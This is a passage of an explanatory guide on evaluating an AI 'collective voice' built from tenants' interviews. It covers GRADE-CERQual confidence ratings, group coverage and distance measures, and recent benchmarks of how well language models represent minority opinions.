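For each component, reviewers rate their concerns as none or very minor, minor, moderate or serious, and give their reasons. Every finding starts at high confidence. A serious concern usually lowers it by at least one level, and several lesser concerns together may lower it by one. High confidence means the finding is highly likely to be a reasonable representation, moderate means this is likely, low means it is possible, and very low means it is unclear.

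Lewin and colleagues recommend that at least two people discuss each rating and avoid lowering it twice for the same problem. They advise against numerical scores, which would suggest more precision than the judgements have. Lewin, Booth and colleagues (2018), who introduce the series, concede that even the four levels are somewhat arbitrary, because confidence lies on a continuum.

The same flaw in method can matter for one finding and not for another. Munthe-Kaas, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in the same series, describe childbirth studies in which the researchers were also health providers. That double role gave little reason to doubt women who said they preferred female practitioners. For a finding that caregivers had examined women roughly, reviewers recorded moderate concerns, because the role could have affected what women reported. If the landlord's own interviewer talked to the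 tenants, the evaluator should worry less about what they said about their neighbours than what they said about the wiring. Some tenants may have kept quiet, so more than eight may have been afraid of the wiring.

Reviewers usually look for such flaws with a checklist. A newer tool, CAMELOT, is specific to this kind of review. FHI, Norway's public health institute, describes it as focusing on how well a study's design and conduct fit its research question and context. For example, a hearing interviewer without a sign language interpreter could follow a good script and still be a poor fit for finding out what deaf tenants knew. *Developing CAMELOT for assessing methodological limitations of qualitative research* (2024) presents CAMELOT as a tool its developers will keep revising as people test it.

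Coherence is how well a finding fits the accounts it summarizes, and a finding can fit accounts that disagree. "Tenants grieved at leaving" fits the interviews badly because eight tenants were relieved, while "Most tenants grieved and some were relieved" fits them well. In their 2015 paper, Lewin and colleagues warn reviewers not to smooth out variation or word findings vaguely to make them seem more coherent. The blended answer "we were a bit sad to go, but it was probably for the best" is vague and hides the difference between the tenants who grieved and those who were relieved.

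To judge adequacy, Glenton, Carlsen and colleagues (2018) ask how rich the data is, meaning whether it has enough detail to understand the experience, and how much of it there is. They set no minimum number of studies or people, because the richness and quantity needed depend on the claim. One in-depth interview can show that an experience is possible, and three can show that people experience the same thing very differently. Shallow data can also support a simple claim. Seventeen studies, many of them superficial, were enough for the finding that parents got too little information about vaccines. But a claim that people living near town preferred doctors to lay health workers raised serious concerns, because it rested on two thin studies whose data didn't explain why distance mattered. Cochrane's training material describes new sliding scales for judging richness, though the CERQual group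 wants to work more on how to use them.

### From an answer to a list of findings

Lewin and colleagues intend the method for well-conducted reviews, in which reviewers have already derived each finding from studies. A model, however, may have made a claim up, so the evaluator should trace each claim to particular passages in the interviews and start it at high confidence only if those passages support it. An invented claim, such as "older people took it harder", shouldn't get a rating, because even "very low" is for findings with some evidence.

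The answer about grief and wiring contains two kinds of claim. The evaluator can check against the records whether eight tenants were relieved and whether most of them lived on the ground floor, because these are counts. The claim that the wiring frightened them is about their experience, so the evaluator can rate it with CERQual, which covers only findings from qualitative data.

A finding also needs the right scope. Lewin and colleagues warn that splitting the evidence too finely makes findings less useful, while using only a few broad findings hides variation. "Some tenants lost neighbours who checked on them" is specific enough for someone to disagree with, whereas "loss of community" is only a label.

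Small changes in wording can change the rating. Cooper, Leon and colleagues (2024), in *Applying GRADE-CERQual to Interpretive Review Findings*, give the example of a preference for homeopathy that is more common among parents in high-income countries. If the finding includes "particularly in high-income countries", it can be rated high confidence. Without those words, the same evidence supports only moderate or low confidence. The evaluator should therefore rate the voice's exact words. If the voice says "we were afraid of the wiring" and the evaluator rates "some of us were afraid" instead, the rating won't apply to the claim listeners heard.

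### Three findings, rated

Suppose the landlord's interviewer spoke to the deaf tenants through an independent interpreter. All four described the day in detail, including what they saw, whom they tried to ask and when they realised they were leaving. Of the 28 tenants who lost their neighbours, only nine described what those neighbours had done for them. Six of the eight relieved tenants said no more than a sentence or two about the wiring.

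| | Lost neighbours | Dangerous wiring | Not informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Tenants lost neighbours who had kept them company, looked out for them, or both | Some tenants were relieved to leave because they thought the wiring was dangerous | Nobody told the deaf tenants about the move in a form they could follow |
| Testimony | 28 interviews | 8 interviews | 4 interviews |
| Methodological limitations | Very minor: tenants had little reason to hide this from the landlord | Moderate: tenants may have held back complaints | Minor: the landlord's interviewer, but an independent interpreter |
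| Coherence | Minor: some interviews don't show what the neighbours had meant to the tenant | Minor: a ground-floor tenant saw nothing wrong with the flats | Very minor: other tenants say staff knocked on doors, which was no use to deaf tenants |
| Adequacy | Moderate: only nine detailed accounts | Serious: mostly a sentence or two | Minor: few people, but detailed accounts from all the deaf leaseholders |
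| Relevance | No concerns, for leaseholders | No concerns, for leaseholders | No concerns, for leaseholders |
| Confidence | Moderate | Low | High |
| Reason | Down one level, mainly for adequacy | Down one level for adequacy, and one for the other concerns together | Minor concerns only |

The finding from four people rates higher than the finding from 28 because it is narrower and better supported. It concerns four people, and all four described what happened. Glenton and colleagues accept that a claim about a very specific group may need fewer studies. The 28 interviews would justify high confidence in a simpler claim, such as "most tenants miss their neighbours", but they contain less evidence about what those neighbours did.

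The confidence rating for the deaf tenants' claim depends on the detail in their accounts. Glenton and colleagues warn that an unexpected claim may need more data than a familiar one. In one review, two studies from Benin and Sierra Leone suggested that hospitals kept mothers or babies until the family paid the bill. The reviewers had serious concerns because there were only two studies, both superficial, and they couldn't tell how common this was or how long it lasted. Similarly, if the deaf tenants had said only "nobody told us", the evaluator wouldn't know whether staff had left a note or whether anyone had tried to explain. If the four had agreed on their story beforehand, the evaluator would have less independent evidence than the number of interviews suggests.

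High confidence in a narrow claim doesn't carry over to a broader one. The same four interviews give much weaker support for "this landlord doesn't inform its deaf tenants", which also covers other blocks and emergencies. They give even weaker support for "officials treat people they find hard to reach as people with nothing to decide", an interpretation no tenant offered.

### Why interpretations are harder to rate

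Cooper and colleagues tested how CERQual handles interpretations by applying it to their own meta-ethnography of why parents accept or refuse childhood vaccines. One descriptive finding was that parents in poorer settings faced obstacles such as distance, childcare and work, which made some less accepting of vaccination. The researchers rated their confidence in this finding as high, although it rested on six studies with relatively thin data. An interpretive finding was that many parents held a worldview shaped by neoliberal ideas of individual choice and responsibility, and that some felt this clashed with vaccination campaigns. This finding drew on 15 studies with a large amount of rich data, but the researchers had only moderate confidence in it.

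The data fit the interpretive finding less closely, because no parent had mentioned neoliberalism and the reviewers had inferred it from what parents said about choice, risk and responsibility. In many of the studies, the researchers also reported little about how they had analysed the data. Cooper and colleagues thought this was unlikely to change a list of practical obstacles, but researchers who had looked harder for contrary evidence might have explained the parents' views differently.

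Cooper and colleagues could not settle how to treat the distance between an interpretation and its data. An interpretation is supposed to go beyond the data, so if that distance always counts against it, every interpretation will rate low. They wondered whether reviewers should instead start by assuming some concern about coherence and have criteria for raising the rating. They also found that several theories could explain the same interviews, and decided to worry only about theories that contradicted their own.

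The tenants' evaluator has the same difficulty with the claim that the landlord moved people without finding out what each household needed. No tenant said this, so the evaluator should rate it separately from the experiences it is meant to explain.

### What a low rating is for

Lewin and colleagues want reviewers to keep even very low-confidence findings in their summary table. Thin evidence doesn't show that an experience is rare, since researchers may not have asked about it. Dropping low-confidence findings would be especially damaging in a collective voice, because few people describe a minority experience, so the evidence for it will often be thin.

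A low rating should lead to more testimony, and the reasons for the rating show what kind is needed. For the claim about the wiring, someone who doesn't work for the landlord should ask the eight relieved tenants what they saw and the other tenants whether they noticed anything. Until then, the voice can say, "Some of us thought the wiring was dangerous, but the interviewer didn't ask much about it." This wording attributes the weakness to the interviews without suggesting that the tenants lied.

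The landlord shouldn't treat low confidence as a reason to wait, because confidence measures how well a claim is supported, not how much harm would follow if it were true. A possible fire risk justifies sending an electrician even though the testimony is thin.

### People who never testified

All 40 leaseholders gave interviews, so a claim about leaseholders has no missing witnesses. But suppose 11 lodgers also lived in the block. Any claim the voice makes about "everyone in the building" would lack their accounts, because one died in the flood, some had no permission to live there and were afraid to come forward, and nobody asked the rest.

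CERQual handles such gaps mainly through relevance. Lewin and colleagues distinguish three problems. Evidence is indirectly relevant if reviewers use it in place of the evidence they wanted, such as studies of bird flu to understand responses to swine flu. It is partially relevant if it covers only part of the question, such as studies from Norway alone for a question about Europe. Its relevance is uncertain if the studies don't describe the people or setting well enough to tell.

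| Missing witness | Evidence available | Problem with relevance | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lodger who died | Her sister's interview | Indirect: the sister can report only what she saw and heard | Attribute the account to the sister, and never speak as the lodger |
| Lodgers who were afraid | Leaseholders' interviews | Partial: leaseholders had a right to live there | Offer confidential interviews with someone independent of the landlord |
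| Lodgers nobody asked | Leaseholders' interviews | Partial | Ask them |
| Someone in an unlabelled recording | The recording | Uncertain: it may not come from this block | Find out who is speaking before using it |

Eight of the 40 leaseholders, or 20 percent, were relieved to leave, but including the missing lodgers could change that figure. For everyone who moved, it could be anywhere from 16 percent (8 of 50), if none of the ten surviving lodgers felt relieved, to 36 percent (18 of 50), if all ten did. We can't tell from the leaseholders' interviews where in that range the true figure is.

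Sometimes silence means that a problem is rare. Lewin and colleagues point out that European parents may not mention dysentery when researchers ask about their children's health, because it isn't common there. But this reasoning only works if someone asked. When reviewers find nothing on a subject they chose in advance, they may need to report that they found no data and could make no rating. The tenants' table should likewise have a row for the lodgers marked "no testimony", and the voice should say that nobody interviewed them.

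A different problem arises when someone withholds existing testimony. Booth, Lewin and colleagues (2018), in the CERQual series, define dissemination bias as a systematic distortion caused by the selective release of studies or findings. It can happen when a funder dislikes a result, or when researchers write up only what seems striking. The archive would be misleading if the landlord withheld four interviews that complained about the wiring, whereas losing four at random to a broken recorder would leave the evaluator with less evidence but no reason to expect a slant. Lodgers whom nobody interviewed don't fit this definition, since they gave no testimony to withhold.

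Dissemination bias may become CERQual's fifth component, but it hasn't yet. Booth and colleagues offered no guidance on rating it because researchers knew too little about it. Weber, Toews and colleagues still described it as a candidate in *Non-dissemination in qualitative health research* (April 2026) and presented their study as groundwork. They followed 1,123 conference abstracts and found no full publication for 22.8 percent of them after six to eight years. Those missing studies don't prove bias, because researchers surveyed in *What happens to qualitative studies initially presented as conference abstracts* (2025) said they hadn't published mainly for lack of time and resources, and rarely because of their findings. Reviewers still work with four components, as in *Digital Health Communication Engagement Experiences of Older Adults in Community Contexts* (2026), which considered selective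 reporting partly under adequacy.

No established rule covers missing testimony, so the evaluator can note beside each finding who withheld or withdrew testimony and, if known, why. Testimony may be missing from the archive because a tenant asked for privacy or because a landlord hid complaints, but only the second reason suggests that someone was trying to influence the result.

### How reviewers misuse the framework

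A landlord who hears that a developer "used GRADE-CERQual" should ask to see the ratings and the reasons for them. *The use of GRADE-CERQual in qualitative evidence synthesis* (2023), an evaluation led by members of the team that coordinates the framework, examined 233 reviews that applied the four-component version and found a serious misuse in 97 of them (42 percent). The most common misuse, in 43 reviews, was rating findings based on a mixture of qualitative and quantitative data. Another 19 reviews used CERQual to check the quality of individual studies, and 13 used it to rate all their findings together or the review as a whole.

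The evaluators then checked the other 136 reviews in detail and had concerns about all but 11. They searched for reviews in August 2020 and judged all of them against guidance from 2018, which many didn't cite, so practice may be better now. Several of the errors would be easy to repeat with a collective voice.

| Error in reviews | The same error with the tenants' voice |
|---|---|
| Rating the whole review | "We have high confidence in the voice" |
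| Rating a theme's title | "Community: high confidence" |
| Counting studies instead of judging concerns | High for 28 interviews, low for 4 |
| Treating coherence as consistency | Marking down relief because most tenants grieved |
| Giving a rating without an explanation | "Moderate", with nothing to show why |

Basing confidence on how many people report an experience would do the most damage, because every minority experience would get a low rating however well people described it. This would bring back the main fault of most-common-answer scoring.

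### A list of what the voice never stated

Even perfect ratings cover only the claims the voice made, so a voice that talked only about lost neighbours could rate well while leaving out 12 tenants. A developer could improve the voice's ratings by making it say less. If it stopped mentioning the wiring, its only low-confidence claim would disappear.

CERQual rates the support for a claim, and that support is the same whether the voice makes the claim in every conversation or in one out of a hundred. The rating therefore can't show what the model will say next time either.

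The evaluator therefore also needs a list of findings that the voice never stated, or stated only when someone asked about them by name. The list should start from the entries made while translating the interviews. The example below assumes the evaluator has run the test conversations, 20 for each opening question.

| Finding | Confidence | When the voice stated it | What staff would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
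| Nobody told the deaf tenants about the move in a form they could follow | High | Never | The landlord's warnings don't reach deaf people |
| Some tenants were relieved to leave because they thought the wiring was dangerous | Low | Only when asked about wiring | A possible fire risk |
| One mother gave up her night shifts after losing the neighbour who minded her son | High, as an account of her own life | Never | The move cost a tenant work |
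| What the move meant to lodgers | No testimony | Never | Unknown |

A claim that a voice never mentions an experience should include the number of answers checked. If a voice mentioned the deaf tenants' experience in 14 percent of its answers to a question, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that 20 answers would all omit it. Finding no mention in 20 answers therefore shows that the experience seldom comes up, but not that it never would.

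An archive of thousands of accounts could produce a very long list. Lewin and colleagues' advice on which findings belong in a review's main table can help the evaluator order it. They favour findings that relate closely to the question, bear on the decision, are new or unexpected, or are likely to affect practice. The deaf tenants come first by those standards, although they are the smallest group of leaseholders. The evaluator can then judge separately which omissions amount to erasure.

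The list can include only what the evaluator noticed in the archive. An experience that the voice leaves out and the evaluator misses won't appear among either the rated claims or the missing ones. Tenants should therefore see the list, and be able to add to it, before the landlord starts using the voice.

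## Measuring how much of each group's experience comes through

Each group's coverage is the share of the voice's answers in which the group's main experience appears. The evaluator needs this measure to help the landlord choose between two voices that both mention the deaf tenants occasionally, because the list of missing findings shows only what a voice left out.

Suppose the evaluator asks each of three voices "What was the move like?" in 100 new conversations and sorts the answers by main theme. An answer counts towards a theme only if it meets the specification, so a softened version of the deaf tenants' complaint doesn't count. Voice A gives 97 answers about loss, 3 about relief and none about not being told. Voice B gives 70 about loss, 20 about relief and 10 about not being told, in exact proportion to the 28, 8 and 4 tenants in those groups. Voice C names all three experiences in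 every answer.

### Three measures

For each group, let w be its share of the tenants, c its coverage, and p the share of answers whose main theme is that group's experience. When every answer has only one theme, c and p are equal.

Mean coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃

Lowest group coverage = min(c₁, c₂, c₃)

Total variation distance = ½ (|p₁ − w₁| + |p₂ − w₂| + |p₃ − w₃|)

Mean coverage is the chance that a tenant picked at random would find their main experience in an answer picked at random. For Voice A it is (0.7 × 0.97) + (0.2 × 0.03) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.685. The distance is the share of answers that would have to change theme to match the tenants' mix of main experiences. Voice A's is ½ (0.27 + 0.17 + 0.10) = 0.27, because 17 of its answers about loss would have to be about relief instead, and another 10 about not being told.

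| | Voice A | Voice B | Voice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention loss, relief, not being told | 97, 3, 0 | 70, 20, 10 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Mean coverage | 0.685 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Lowest group coverage | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Distance from the tenants' 70/20/10 split | 0.27 | 0 | Depends on the counting |

Voice A never mentions the deaf tenants' experience, yet it has a higher mean than Voice B, which represents everyone in proportion. When each answer has one theme, an answer about loss adds 0.007 to the mean, one about relief adds 0.002 and one about not being told adds 0.001. A developer can therefore always raise the mean by replacing a minority's answer with the majority's. The highest mean for a voice of this kind is 0.70, which it gets by talking only about loss. Most-common-answer scoring has the same fault.

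Giving each group equal weight doesn't solve the problem. If a voice names only one experience at a time, its three coverages always add up to 1, so their plain average is a third for Voice A, Voice B and any other such voice. Wu and Bodhwani compare averaging over all observations, averaging over groups and reporting the worst-served group, and conclude that none is right for every purpose.

Lowest group coverage does expose Voice A. But a developer who tried to maximise it with one-theme answers would devote a third of them to each experience, so 33 answers in 100 would be about the deaf tenants. That might suit a landlord looking for problems to fix, but it would mislead one who wanted to know how common each problem was. The distance of 0.37 would reveal this distortion.

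The distance can also be small when a voice leaves out an answer entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with the same proportions as the tenants, in which people divide 70/20/10 among three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.10, although the model has dropped an answer that one person in ten gave. A voice can leave out a whole group and add no more to the distance than that group's share of the community, so losing a group that makes up 1 percent may add only 0.01.

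Distance is least useful for Voice C, whose answers have no single main theme. If the evaluator counts mentions, each experience gets a third of them, and the distance is 0.37, worse than Voice A's. If Voice C's answers also include how many tenants had each experience, the evaluator can compare those numbers with the interviews instead. The distance is zero if every answer gives the numbers as 28, 8 and 4.

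Voice C could also reach full coverage by naming every view it can think of, so Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people hold. If Voice C added "older people took it harder" and "the new flats are too noisy", and no tenant had said either, its coverage would still be 1, but its validity would be 3/5.

*Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses another measure for summaries, Equal Coverage. It averages the absolute differences between each group's coverage and the average over all documents. If we treat the 40 interviews as the documents and the 100 answers as the summary, Voice A scores 0.54, Voice B 0.31 and Voice C 0, where lower is fairer. This order is sensible, but a voice that said only "the move was hard" would also score 0, because it would cover every group equally badly. A related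 measure in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024), Coverage Parity, checks whether the same group is repeatedly underrepresented across many sets of documents. Applying it to the tenants would require many questions, since a group might be covered poorly on one question and well on the next.

The evaluator should report each group's coverage separately and use the lowest to decide whether the voice passes. The evaluator should also report the distance, to check whether the voice makes a rare experience sound common. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) similarly reports both coverage and a measure of distance.

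### How many answers to collect

If a theme appears in a share p of a voice's answers, the chance that n separate answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the theme at least once, that probability must be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Share of answers with the theme | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

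The protocol for testing disagreement uses 20 conversations per question. With that many, an evaluator would have about a one in eight chance of missing a theme that appears in 10 percent of answers. An evaluator looking for several themes needs even more answers. If a voice divided its answers equally among ten themes, an evaluator who collected 29 answers would miss at least one theme about 40 percent of the time.

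Seeing a theme once doesn't show how common it is. Voice B mentioned the deaf tenants in 10 of 100 answers. By the Wilson formula, that is consistent with a true rate between 6 and 17 percent. Voice A mentioned them in none of its 100 answers, which is strong evidence that it seldom does, but its true rate could still be almost 3 percent.

This arithmetic assumes that the conversations are independent. If the developer has set the model to always choose the likeliest next word, 100 conversations may produce nearly the same answer 100 times, and the evaluator will learn little more from them than from one. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested five fairly small open models at two temperatures. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the models' average coverage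 of people's ideas was 0.21 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.50 at 1.0. At the higher temperature, more of the output also fell outside the range of what people had written. The evaluator should therefore test the voice at the temperature staff will use.

Yang and colleagues also compared the models with people. They turned each response into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and counted a person's response as covered if a model's output fell near enough to it. Then they measured how much of the first sample of people a second, equally large sample covered. People covered about 89 percent on each of three tasks, while the models averaged between 35 and 47 percent. The gap was widest for unusual responses. The tasks were creative, including Harry Potter fan fiction, so the results are weak evidence about testimony, but the comparison is worth copying because it shows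 what score is realistic. An evaluator with thousands of accounts could set half aside to make the same comparison. With 40 interviews, each half would contain about two deaf tenants, too few for a meaningful comparison.

### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

Models also fall short on political and social opinions. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,208 Americans and eight models, measured how many of the different viewpoints on a question a model's answer represented. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. But they answered from their general training, whereas a collective voice works from people's accounts.

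*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested models that were given people's accounts. For its dataset, DeliberationBank, 300 Americans wrote opinions on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how AI has changed people's lives. Five models then produced 750 summaries of sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion and then rated how well the summary represented it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether they would approve of policymakers using it, and compared it with another summary.

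Zhu and colleagues wanted to score far more summaries than people could read, so they first asked existing language models to give the same ratings. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's never reached 0.4 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). They then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. On the other 900, its ratings of how well a summary represented someone had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings. DeliberationJudge scored summaries from 18 models, comparing each summary with every opinion that had gone into it.

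Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Giving a model more opinions to summarise improved its score, but adding opinions beyond about 100 made little difference.

To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and treated those who said yes as a minority. Every model's summaries scored lower with these people than with the rest. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

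They also had software pick out statistically unusual opinions, and these scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036 and varied little between models. As a control, they split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes. The gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the original gap.

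Zhu and colleagues rescaled the judge's five-point ratings to run from 0.25 to 0.75, so one rating point equals 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is therefore about two thirds of a point, which is big enough to matter. The typical gap, 0.036, is under a third of a point, which suggests that the summaries represented minority opinions somewhat less well rather than leaving them out.

An average can also hide Voice A's fault. A score of 0.5 might mean that a summary half represents everyone with an unusual opinion, or that it represents some of them fully and others not at all. About one person in nine said they held a minority view on tariffs, so closing even the 0.08 gap would raise a model's overall score for representing people by less than 0.01. A developer who chose a model by its ranking would therefore have little reason to close the gap.

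### Two kinds of minority

Most people who called themselves a minority did not hold unusual opinions. Of everyone in either group, under 10 percent were in both. For tariffs, the published figures appear to mean that 18 of the 1,000 people were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of the same sizes would have about 12 people in common, so knowing that someone feels outnumbered barely helps predict whether their opinion is unusual.

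One person wrote that they weren't sure about tariffs and that "more data is needed", and felt in the minority although many others wrote much the same. Another used AI to help brew kombucha, which was very unusual, but didn't feel in the minority. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the summaries underrepresent people who feel outnumbered and people with unusual opinions for different reasons. Those who feel outnumbered may express themselves less confidently or clearly, while the models may pass over unusual opinions because they focus on common patterns.

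Neither group matches the minority experiences this evaluator needs to find. Some of the eight relieved tenants may assume everyone was glad to leave, so they would say no if asked whether they were in a minority. A tenant who grieved for her neighbours may feel alone in her grief and say yes, although 27 others also lost their neighbours.

The software has a different weakness. It is better at finding one unusual person, such as the kombucha brewer, than a small group with a shared grievance. It converts each opinion to a point and checks whether the point lies in a sparser region than its 20 nearest neighbours do. If 30 people in an archive of 1,000 accounts told much the same story, they would be one another's neighbours, so the software might flag none of them even though they made up only 3 percent of the community. Zhu and colleagues also had it flag the most unusual tenth of opinions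 within each stance or topic, so it would report a minority of that size even if everyone in the community agreed.

The evaluator should therefore define the groups by translating the accounts, as described earlier, and use the other two methods as checks. If a tenant says their experience differed from most people's but the evaluator grouped them with the majority, the evaluator may have misread the interview. Someone should also reread any account the software flags.

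### Could the judge have caused the gap?

All the reported gaps are differences between DeliberationJudge's scores, not between people's own ratings. If the judge tends to score opinions low when they are worded in an unfamiliar way, it would produce a gap even when the summary represented those opinions well. The random split can't rule this out, because both random groups contain the same mixture of common and unusual opinions, so any such bias would cancel out.

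There are reasons to suspect this kind of bias. The judge learned from 3,600 examples, which by definition include few unusual opinions. It also did worse on unfamiliar material: when Zhu and colleagues tested it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, the correlation between its judgments of representation and people's fell from 0.47 to 0.20. Finally, the software chose unusual opinions by how far their text was from other texts, so a judge that relied partly on similar wording would mark down the same opinions.

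That explanation works less well for people who called themselves a minority, since the software had no part in choosing them. But many of them wrote hesitantly, and the judge might give a hesitant opinion a low score whatever the summary contained. The gap appeared with all 18 models, but that does little to rule out this possibility, because the same judge scored them all.

The measurement could also understate a real gap, because a judge that is unsure tends to give middling scores. The summaries probably do underrepresent minority opinions, but the gap could be larger or smaller than measured.

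Existing data can show whether the judge is causing the gap between its scores for common and unusual opinions. The 4,500 people who rated summaries each wrote down their own opinion first, so researchers could identify those with unusual opinions and check whether they felt less well represented. If people's own ratings show the same gap as the judge's scores for the same summaries, the judge isn't the cause.

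Replacing or correcting the judge wouldn't remove the need for this check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate model judges were less biased but still biased, and recommends reporting their bias separately for different parts of the data. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a way to correct a judge's errors group by group, but warns that it may not protect groups missing from the correction data. Four deaf tenants would probably be missing from any such data.

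### What three community benchmarks can detect

DeliberationBank treats Americans as one public, but three other benchmarks compare models with particular communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses votes on Reddit, *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) uses Reddit comments on news about COVID-19, and *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) uses comments that the American public sent to federal agencies about proposed rules. A benchmark can measure how well a model represents a minority within a community only if its data preserve differences among the members.

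| Benchmark | Size | Differences within a community |
|---|---|---|
| CommunityBench | 6,919 Reddit forums, 17 models | Partly: it estimates how votes divide, but not who cast them |
| CARE | 207 Reddit forums, 2 models | Partly: it measures the spread of reactions, but only among the most upvoted |
| DOCKETBench, the test built on DOCKET | 558 proposed rules, 5 models | Partly: it keeps separate claims, but not how many people made each |

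CommunityBench gives a model a profile of a forum, a post and about four real comments on it. In one task, the model picks the comment that members preferred, and the best model was right 40 percent of the time. This again tests only whether the model can find the most common answer. In another task, the model predicts how the votes divided among the comments, which is closer to what it must do to speak for a whole community. The best model's ranking of the comments had a correlation of only 0.17 with the real one.

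The same task shows why distance shouldn't be the only measure. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were closer to the real split of votes than any other model's, by a measure similar to total variation distance. But it identified the most popular comment only 10 percent of the time, and its ranking of the comments was no better than chance. Votes were often fairly evenly spread, so a model could probably get a small distance by predicting a nearly even split every time.

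Models did much better at naming the forum that had produced a set of votes, and GPT-4o was right 84 percent of the time. However, it kept 92 percent of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes, so it was mostly recognising what members discuss rather than what they think. Models were also less accurate for forums with fewer subscribers.

The vote counts are estimates, because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment. The voters are also unknown, so if a fifth of the votes went to "glad to get out" on one post and a fifth to "the wiring scared me" on another, the benchmark couldn't show whether the same people cast both sets of votes.

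CARE tests whether telling a model about the community helps. Wen and colleagues had two Gemini models write one comment on each news story, first without being told which forum it was for, then with the forum's name, and then with its description and an instruction to reason step by step. With the name, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at reproducing which forums were generally more negative than others. On individual stories, though, the share of its comments with the right attitude rose only from 59 to 63 percent. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share fell from 63 to 62 percent.

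The average also doesn't show which communities gained. When Gemini 3.1 Pro learned the forum's name, its tone became more accurate for 95 forums and less accurate for 75. With the description and the reasoning as well, results were better for 88 forums and worse for 88 than when it knew nothing about them. Wen and colleagues do not establish what kinds of community lose. An evaluator who tests a supposedly improved version of the tenants' voice should therefore compare each group's coverage before and after, since an improvement for the majority could hide a loss for the deaf tenants.

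The models' comments were also less varied than people's. Wen and colleagues found 206 different tones, such as "resentful" or "teasing", among the most upvoted real comments, one per story. The models wrote the same number of comments and used between 112 and 139 tones. This probably understates the difference, because the benchmark includes at most five comments per story, chosen by votes, and so leaves out reactions that most members disliked.

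DOCKETBench asks a model how a proposed rule should change and compares its claims with claims that people submitted. Between 18 and 30 percent of the models' claims matched one that a person had made (validity), and the models made between 27 and 40 percent of people's claims (coverage). Asking a model to write as seven kinds of commenter in turn, such as a union or a company, raised coverage to as much as 60 percent, but mainly because most models then wrote three to six times as many claims. Validity barely changed. A model can therefore cover more of what people said by making more claims, without understanding them any better.

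Spangher and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed with each group of commenters when both addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed most with government bodies, at rates of up to 68 percent, and the fifth, GPT-5, agreed most with industry. Four agreed least with labour unions, at rates as low as 26 percent. Telling GPT-5 Mini to write from particular groups' perspectives changed its rate of agreement with unions by only one point.

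The most important result for a collective voice is that GPT-5 Mini argued from personal experience less often than people did, in 0.8 percent of its claims compared with 5.8 percent of the claims in people's comments. The model made claims about procedure more often, in 60.3 percent of its claims compared with 15.7 percent of people's. It opposed a proposal outright in 5.1 percent of its claims, while people did so in 30.4 percent of theirs. A model that spoke for tenants in the same way would turn "I saw the vans before I saw a letter" into a recommendation that the landlord review its communication procedures.

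DOCKETBench can detect a missing claim even if only one person made it, which makes it the best of the three at finding rare experiences. But Spangher and colleagues merged near-identical comments to keep organised campaigns from dominating, so the benchmark can't measure whether a model gets the proportions right. Its seven categories of commenter are also very broad. "Individual" covers every private citizen who wrote in, and a model could agree with most of them while contradicting everyone with a particular disability.

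None of these three benchmarks gave a model the full testimony of the community it was judged against. When Spangher and colleagues added a few relevant facts from comments on other rules to GPT-5's prompt, the share of its claims that matched a real claim rose from 18 to 25 percent, a bigger gain than any persona produced. They concluded that the models lacked information more than instructions. A voice built on 40 interviews should have that information, so if one group's coverage is still low, the evaluator needs to find out where that group's experience was lost.

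## Finding where an experience was lost

Suppose the evaluator collects 100 answers to "What was the move like?" and none mentions that the deaf tenants were told nothing. The landlord asks the developer to fix the voice, but the right fix depends on where the experience was lost. Retraining the model would waste money if the software that cleaned the transcripts had already deleted the deaf tenants' words.

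Four questions help to find where an experience was lost. The evaluator should ask them in order, because any "no" must be dealt with before the later questions are worth asking.

| Question | How to check | What a "no" means | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the experience in the archive? | Read the interviews, and list who gave none | The model could only invent it | Interview the people who are missing |
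| Did it survive selection and cleaning? | Count each group's accounts before and after every step | Software or an editor removed it | Change that step and restore the accounts |
| Can the model state it when asked directly? | "How did the deaf tenants find out that they were moving?" | The account isn't reaching the model, or the model can't use it | Put the account in the prompt; if that fails, retrain or replace the model |
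| Does it come up in an open account? | "What was the move like?" | The model can state it, but its usual answer leaves it out | Change the instructions, or the training that produced the usual answer |

Fixing one fault may reveal another at a later step, so the evaluator should repeat the later questions after each fix. If the answer to all four questions is "yes", the mistake is probably in the scoring. For example, whoever marked the 100 answers may have searched for "deaf" and missed "some of us couldn't hear the knocking".

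### Losses before the model runs

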